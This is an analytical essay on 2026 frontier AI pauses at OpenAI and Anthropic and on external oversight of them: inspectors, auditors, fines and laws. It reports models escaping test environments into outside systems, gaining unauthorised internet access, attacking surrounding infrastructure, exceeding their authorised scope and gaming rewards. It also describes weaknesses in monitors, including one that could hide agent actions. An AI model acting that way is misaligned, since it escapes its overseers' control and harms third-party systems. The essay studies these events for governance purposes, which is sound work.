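| OpenAI, August training pause | No; it followed an incident | Hugging Face, whose systems the models had entered | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks | New isolation and monitoring rules for each job | Partly: METR reviewed the incident |
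| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level | Yes | OpenAI's testers | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient | Partly: OpenAI planned outside tests |
| OpenAI, September pause | Not for so wide a pause; it followed an incident | OpenAI's monitoring | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | Repairs, after OpenAI's own agents had attacked the defences | Very little |
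| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | No figure; a judgement | OpenAI's researchers | Release | A better balance between ability and unauthorised behaviour | No |
| Anthropic, summer halt | No; it followed incidents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Outside cyber evaluations and some training | New monitoring and test rules | Not yet: Anthropic planned a METR review |
| Anthropic, November delay | No; a judgement | Nobody reported a new problem | The next model's pretraining, for at least six weeks, and some releases | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety | Partly, through evaluators inside the company |

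### OpenAI's August training pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

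OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not require this pause. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. The nearest provision for a failed safeguard is OpenAI's promise to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a looser reason for slowing down. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety".

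While the work was stopped, OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming it. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff reviewed the jobs one by one, and each could restart only under stronger isolation. All reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol also needed new monitoring. The company estimated that this monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work used, a requirement that continues after the pause.

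### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused all internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a written threshold causing a developer to pause work. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, much as a relief valve opens before the pressure reaches the safety limit.

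OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer hosting the browser.

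In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. So on the public record, Astra was never officially Critical without adequate safeguards. OpenAI can fairly say that it had treated the model as possibly Critical for more than three weeks and used that time to build the safeguards. But the company made both findings itself and chose when to announce them, so the written duty to stop never required it to stop when it wanted to continue.

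That duty was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of Astra's development. By 18 August some training and evaluation met the new controls and continued, while many other jobs remained paused. This complied only if the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, which can't be determined from the framework because it never described one. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Eleven days after OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it had still not done so. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

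The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but sets no numerical threshold. In one set of tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried ten such tricks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, including filters and the detection of suspicious accounts.

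It also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Even if Astra had made no such attempt in 300 tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as 1 per cent by the 3/n rule.

OpenAI released Astra but restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities, starting with a small group of testers. The framework allows this because its possible safeguards include limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

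### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI had by then published a rule for such cases, which sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue after an alert. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

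The September job nevertheless continued for about two and a half hours. An unplanned route to the internet should presumably get the highest alert priority, and if this one did, the job ran well over an hour past OpenAI's deadline. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which was much more than the rule required.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and reported that it had found no way out to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That wording doesn't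 rule out a route that a more determined agent could find.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside OpenAI could have objected in time. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a trial review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

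OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it had no way to know whether other developers were meeting comparable standards. A company in that position has a reason to keep its pauses short, and it also decides when the repairs are good enough.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

News outlets reported on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had launched that month. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and says the company needed to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

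OpenAI's framework provides for such a decision. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and may recommend stronger ones or advise against release. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. But the framework doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its instructions before OpenAI must withhold it, so other leaders could have seen the same results and released the model without breaking a written rule.

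The case also shows that one model's good results may not carry over to the next, even within weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Four weeks later, Astra's successor was having problems staying within its own scope.

OpenAI had made a smaller decision of this kind before the Hugging Face incident became public. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees with limited access to a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to write new evaluations.

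### Anthropic's summer halt

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of its tests.

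Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal cyber evaluations. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are the practice tasks and simulated systems used to train models. Its own framework had no general requirement to take these steps. Two weeks before publishing these details, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

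By 31 August both kinds of evaluation had resumed, along with most of the training. Some training environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic had built an automatic monitor that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment was sealed and to make sure that its tasks could be solved, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. Testers were to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it had no access, because an instruction still applies if the model finds a connection, while a false claim leaves it to work out what else is untrue.

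Anthropic's normal checks missed the break-ins. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress notes that the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, until Anthropic began a review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The later review covered 141,000 runs. If each of the three break-ins happened in a single run, a random check of 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 10 per cent would have had about a 27 per cent chance. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

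The developer had been more willing to stop earlier in the year, when its own staff saw the problem. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in over 10 per cent of those in use. No outsider forced either decision. But these internal checks also eroded, as human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms.

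### The six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. WPXI reports that he said the delay of at least six weeks was meant to meet a higher standard of safety and was not a response to any particular incident. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse.

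Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

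Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay, and Anthropic may discover better ways to train a model. The run that starts in January could then produce a stronger model than one started in November. The company is using the time to move well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, which should make the model safer if they find and fix real problems.

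Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic's progress justifies the restart. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not set a numerical threshold. Anthropic also set the original start date itself, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay it would have needed anyway. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators with access like that of employees had begun work at the company, and they may be able to check both points.

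Anthropic's shares, on the market for less than two weeks, rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise to the news. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because according to Business Standard, Anthropic also disclosed that day that its models had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to encryption, which could also have raised the share price.

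### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This small limit is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement. Safety research with the model can begin as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

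The 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days per model, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would double their speed, the work they do during the wait would have taken 7 days with it, so they lose 7 days. If it would make them only a quarter faster, they lose about 3 days, and if it would make them ten times faster, nearly 13. The wait therefore slows research most when each new model would speed it up a great deal, which is when slowing it is most useful.

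Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous abilities, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, six waits of up to 14 days would add at most 84 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he would like the law to require.

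The rule's wording is also open to dispute, because Anthropic would have to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether the rule covers a partly trained copy that is already better than the previous model. If approval for internal use takes ten days anyway, the wait adds only four. Still, the rule has a clear trigger and a fixed length, and Anthropic announced it before the next model was ready. An evaluator inside the company could use computer records to check whether Anthropic followed it, but nobody could check a promise to be satisfied before proceeding that way.

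### Restraint, or reaction to events

The sacrifices developers made support the view that self-restraint worked. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned release while its rivals were free to continue, and Anthropic delayed its next model even though no new incident had forced it to. The Critical threshold was also partly effective. After tests showed that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI tightened its controls before release rather than after an attack by a customer.

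Most of the record better fits the opposite reading, that the limits followed events. Three of the six cases in the table began with an incident, two with a judgement and only one with a written threshold. In July another company noticed the intrusion first, and Anthropic looked for its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Most of the new rules on isolation, monitoring and outside testing came after failures of the kind they were meant to prevent.

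Even Astra's case is mixed. OpenAI assessed the model separately from the Hugging Face incident, so the threshold might well have caused a stop even if the incident hadn't happened. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to build Astra's safeguards, and nobody can know how strong they would have been otherwise.

Learning from incidents, as aviation did, is too slow for the catastrophes that safety frameworks exist to prevent. Putting a safeguard in writing also doesn't guarantee that it will be applied. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months.

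The record also includes only what the companies chose to disclose or what reporters found out. If a company quietly decided that a model had not reached a threshold, there would be no pause to count. Developers were willing to stop in 2026, but stopping depended on leaders who could have decided otherwise, and in most cases something had to go wrong first. Before pretraining starts, Anthropic could publish which results would make it wait longer, so that its January decision would be easier to judge.

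## Inspectors, auditors and penalties

The AI developers that paused work in 2026 decided for themselves when to stop and restart. An outside body can take over part of that decision, but it needs access to the work, the expertise to understand it, independence from the company, the power to stop the work, and a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule.

Weakness in any one of these can make the others useless. For example, the factory that returns cooling water to a river may have to keep that water at or below 25°C. An inspector who can read only its published figures will never see the readings it left out, and one who knows nothing about sensors won't notice that the thermometer is in the wrong place. An inspector who hopes to work for the factory next year may prefer not to look. If the inspector can only write a critical letter, the factory can keep releasing hot water. And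 if breaking the limit saves the factory a million a year, it can pay a fine of 10,000 every month and still save 880,000.

### When a fine costs less than obeying

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion can release a model a month early by skipping a required test. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.5 billion, but the company thinks a regulator has only a 20 per cent chance of catching and fining it. The expected fine is then $0.3 billion, about two days' sales.

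A month's lead could easily be worth more than that. If the early release brings in $1 billion of extra profit, the company gains $0.7 billion on average by breaking the rule. A regulator could remove the gain by raising the fine above $5 billion, or by keeping the fine and raising the chance of catching the company above two-thirds. It could also take the model off the market for, say, four months. If each month cost the company $1 billion, the expected cost of the breach would rise to $1.1 billion.

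The calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which make a real breach more expensive. It also assumes the regulator imposes the maximum fine, which regulators rarely do.

Fines work poorly against the largest harms, because a model that helped somebody start an epidemic would do more damage than any company could pay for, and the fine would come afterwards. They are more useful for punishing earlier failures, such as skipping a test or making a false statement about one, while there is still time to prevent the harm.

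### Inspectors who work at the plant

Since the late 1970s, the NRC has stationed *resident inspectors*, who are government employees, full time at American nuclear power plants. The owner must give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors normally move on within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Owners pay for most of the NRC's work through fees, but they can't choose their inspector or withhold the money after a bad report.

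An inspector who is always on site is much more likely to find a breach than a team that visits occasionally. Suppose a plant runs for three weeks with a safety system switched off. A team that visits for one week a year has about an 8 per cent chance of being there at any point in that time. A resident inspector with a 10 per cent chance of noticing the fault each working day has a 79 per cent chance of noticing it within the 15 working days. With a 79 per cent chance of being caught, the $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of about $1.2 billion, more than the month's lead was worth.

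Resident inspectors still see only a small part of what happens at a plant, and may not recognise a problem when they see one. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors, yet acid ate through the steel of its reactor lid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the power to order a shutdown but hesitated to use it, so access and legal power were not enough.

### Relying on the company's own engineers

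The FAA relies heavily on *delegation* to check aircraft designs. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. These employees know the aircraft better than most officials do, and they cost the government little. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

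The weakness is that these employees depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers. According to the House Transportation Committee's report on the two 737 MAX crashes, 39 per cent of those who answered a 2016 Boeing survey felt potential undue pressure. The FAA also depended on information from Boeing. In 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, the software involved in both crashes. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, about a quarter of 1 per cent of Boeing's 2018 revenue, although compensation brought the total to more than $2.5 billion.

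A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of these employees and makes it an offence for their supervisors to interfere with them. Even so, in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations and for interfering with safety officials' independence. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the authorised engineers to sign off a 737 MAX to keep to the delivery schedule, although the engineer had found that it did not meet the standards.

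The FAA had already imposed a stronger penalty. After a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, the agency barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. For more than a year the cap had little effect, because Boeing's own production problems and a strike kept output below 38. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, and Boeing planned to seek further increases of five at a time.

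Once Boeing could build more aircraft than the cap allowed, the cap cost it much more than the proposed fine would. If the company could have built four more aircraft a month and received $50 million for each, the cap would have delayed $200 million of revenue every month, more than 60 times the fine. The cap also gave Boeing a reason to improve its quality control, because doing so was the way to get the cap raised. An AI regulator could use a similar penalty, such as limiting the computing power a developer may use for training until its monitoring works.

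### Reports without punishment

Inspectors miss most small mistakes, and people who fear punishment will not report their own. The FAA therefore funds a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. NASA can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, so pilots have less reason to distrust it. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share what they learn.

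A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can escape a fine or suspension if the FAA later finds out about it from another source. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. It encourages honest reports, and its limits prevent pilots from using a report to avoid the penalty for breaking a rule on purpose.

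Reports are most useful for showing what can go wrong, so that an inspector can look for it elsewhere. The number of reports doesn't show how often mistakes happen. If reports about one airport double, there may be twice as many mistakes, or pilots may have begun to trust the reporting system more.

A similar system could help with AI because employees often see trouble first. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have worried that their companies' most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. An engineer who accidentally left a training environment connected to the internet should be able to report it without losing their job. But the immunity should not cover the company, or a developer could release a model without the required tests and avoid the fine by reporting itself.

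### AI laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

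| Law | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine for the $50 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Enforceable from August 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
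| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A company with a turnover of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The American fines are therefore too small to deter it on their own, although a public finding that it had lied about safety could hurt it in other ways.

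Two other states have taken different approaches. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, while Connecticut focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers. The audits address a weakness in laws that mainly require companies to publish information, since otherwise nobody has to check it.

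An auditor can only check a company against the document it has submitted. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as a sign that the company will give the state one document and use another for its real decisions. There may be a more innocent reason, such as wanting to go beyond the law without making every extra promise legally binding. But if the legal document promises less, a company can weaken the stricter one without breaking the law.

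### The American government's powers

Congress has not passed any of the proposed federal laws on independent audits, incident reports or shutdown powers, so the federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order arranging for the government to review powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) describes the order as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for each review, but PPC Land reports that the final order cut this to 30 after the industry objected.

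The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary too. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Whether the companies will keep to it is uncertain. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, cites research finding that AI companies kept only about 52 per cent of such promises.

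The US government has stopped a release at least once, but with a law written for another purpose. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) quotes Representative Ted Lieu's complaint that the Commerce Department, "embarrassingly", had to use an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time because of their hacking abilities. Export laws exist to control which foreigners can get a technology, so they are a poor basis for deciding how dangerous a model may be at home, or what its developer must do to get permission to release it.

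Lieu supports a bill that would require AI companies to report incidents and to prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Developers would know in advance what the government expected of them, as a nuclear plant's owner does from the reactor's technical specifications.

### A law or an agreement between companies

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI published different proposals for limiting frontier AI within hours of each other. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law based on five principles, which he has made considerably stricter since June. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared AI with aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. He now wants that power to cover training and internal use as well.

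A power over releases alone would not have covered the OpenAI model that gained internet access during training in September.

| Question | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's shared standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | Congress and government agencies | AI developers, by agreement |
| Who tests the models? | Agencies, or outside testers they license | Not specified |
| When must a developer stop? | When the risk is unacceptable, or a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards | When a model would pass a capability threshold without sufficient safeguards |
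| Must developers wait before using a new model to build its successor? | Yes, for 60 to 90 days | No such rule |
| What happens to a developer that refuses? | The government can block training or release | Not specified |

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind reckless ones, and accepts that interpreting the standards will take judgement. But a company gains the same month's lead by breaking an agreement as by breaking a law. Diario TI points out that OpenAI does not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The only penalty a company could expect is therefore damage to its reputation if others found out.

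OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their release. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, in September 2026 Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements and independent auditors, but thought that companies should not wait for a law. Congress may take years to pass one, which is a good reason to begin with an agreement. A law could then adopt the agreement's thresholds and add inspectors and penalties.

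Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast AI can help to build better AI. People would have 60 to 90 days to study a new model before it took part in research on its successor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*, quotes Amodei's comparison with a control rod, the part of a reactor that absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that an agency could extend the wait. The law would also need to specify what the developer must find out before the wait ends, because a wait alone does not guarantee that anyone will use the time well.

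How the government would block a model is not settled either. In September, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes a company official as saying that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Involving a judge would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. But a court case can take months, so the law would need a way to keep the model off the market in the meantime.

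### Who chooses the auditor

Governments can't easily hire enough people who understand frontier AI, so most proposals rely partly on private auditors. Auditors can have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

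A company that can choose its auditor will be tempted to look for a lenient one. Suppose each of five auditing firms has an independent 30 per cent chance of approving a model it should reject. A developer that can try all five has an 83 per cent chance of getting the model approved. If somebody else assigns a single auditor, the chance is 30 per cent. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal would therefore rate evaluators, assign them to companies and exclude any with financial ties to the developer. It also includes penalties for false statements, which would make it riskier for a company to mislead an honest auditor.

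Brundage and colleagues would make auditors wait before taking a job at an AI developer, and make developers' former staff wait before auditing. They want auditors to choose their own tests, since a company that picks the tests can leave out the ones its model would fail. They would also give companies a chance to correct factual errors before an audit comes out, without letting them change its conclusions.

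*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI company, are the closest thing frontier AI has to resident inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them employee-like access. Thezvi argues that the companies have not fully kept this promise, because they want to protect trade secrets and find full access expensive and inconvenient. Unlike the NRC's inspectors, who have a legal right to access, embedded evaluators today rely on the company's invitation, which it could narrow or withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

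Amodei's law would make embedded evaluators compulsory. They would match resident inspectors only if the company could not dismiss them and a regulator had to respond to their warnings. An evaluator who can report a fault only to the people who want to continue training has no more power than an employee with the same concern.

### International red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and others asked governments to agree on AI *red lines* by the end of 2026. A red line is an absolute ban on a use or a type of behaviour. The campaign's examples included bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on letting AI systems copy themselves without human involvement. According to Jackson, the campaign suggested that governments draft the bans, scientists publish standards for verifying them, and international forums endorse them by the end of 2026, with a binding treaty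 to follow.

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was still asking states to begin work on a common framework for AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it ready within a year, almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Even then, the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

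Political support has grown, though. HeadTopics reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier models, and that 17 states and 10 AI developers have endorsed another call, from a summit hosted by France. But Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to Guterres's plan. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most frontier developers work.

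The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which may be useful in a crisis but does not limit what either may build. Talks on autonomous weapons offer little encouragement. In November, countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. The talks were then in their 14th year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

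Some rules are also hard to verify. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is clear, but no nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine the computers that control its missiles. States could more easily check a rule about large training runs, because these need data centres full of chips and a great deal of electricity.

### Objections to outside control

A regulator can end up serving the industry it is supposed to control, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary published on a conservative website, argues that Amodei's rules would give safety organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic power over the whole industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's lengthy writing about controlling AI never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it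 off.

HotAir gives no good evidence that Amodei designed his plan for this purpose, but the conflict of interest is a real danger. Few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or taken money from one. Assigning auditors, publishing their financial ties and requiring waiting periods between jobs would reduce the problem. In June, Amodei did address abuse by officials. He asked for safeguards against political favouritism and for the blocking power to be limited to four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A right of appeal to a court would also help.

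Le Pogam also argues that rules only rich companies can afford will protect those companies from competition. The cost would be small for the largest developers. Fifty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or 0.05 per cent of turnover for the company with a $50 billion turnover. A start-up with sales of $20 million could not pay that, so the rules should exempt it unless it trains a model as powerful as the leaders' models. This exemption is a reasonable compromise as long as small companies cannot raise enough money to train such a model.

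Amodei has acknowledged that regulators often lack the knowledge to make good decisions, and that rules written too early may miss the real danger. He used this to justify asking only for transparency until 2026. These are good reasons to review the rules often and to let inspectors see the work up close, but weak reasons to wait, because officials will learn little about frontier models if they never see inside the companies.

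Some critics think Amodei's plan does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the temptation to judge each new model just safe enough. It would still need inspectors and a test for when a model is too powerful.

Trump's main objection is that strict rules would let China catch up. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, a waiting period would delay developers by half its length if the new model would double the speed of research. Two such models a year, each with a 90-day wait, would therefore set American developers back 90 days a year. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If China had no similar rule and nothing else changed, the waits would use up a six-month lead in two years.

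Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists his proposals, including blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and making it harder to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If Chinese developers rely heavily on such copying, they will also slow down when American models improve more slowly. But chips may get past export controls, and China may develop its own, so a law that depends on the American lead should let an agency shorten the wait if the lead shrinks. The agency should have to publish its evidence, since every developer has a reason to claim that a rival is about to overtake it.

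Governments can also impose conditions on foreign developers that want to sell in their countries. The European rules apply to any company, including American and Chinese ones, that offers a model in the EU. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her government to buy AI only with the right to switch it off. Barbados is too small a market to have much influence by itself, but developers would find it harder to refuse a group of countries that demanded the same right.
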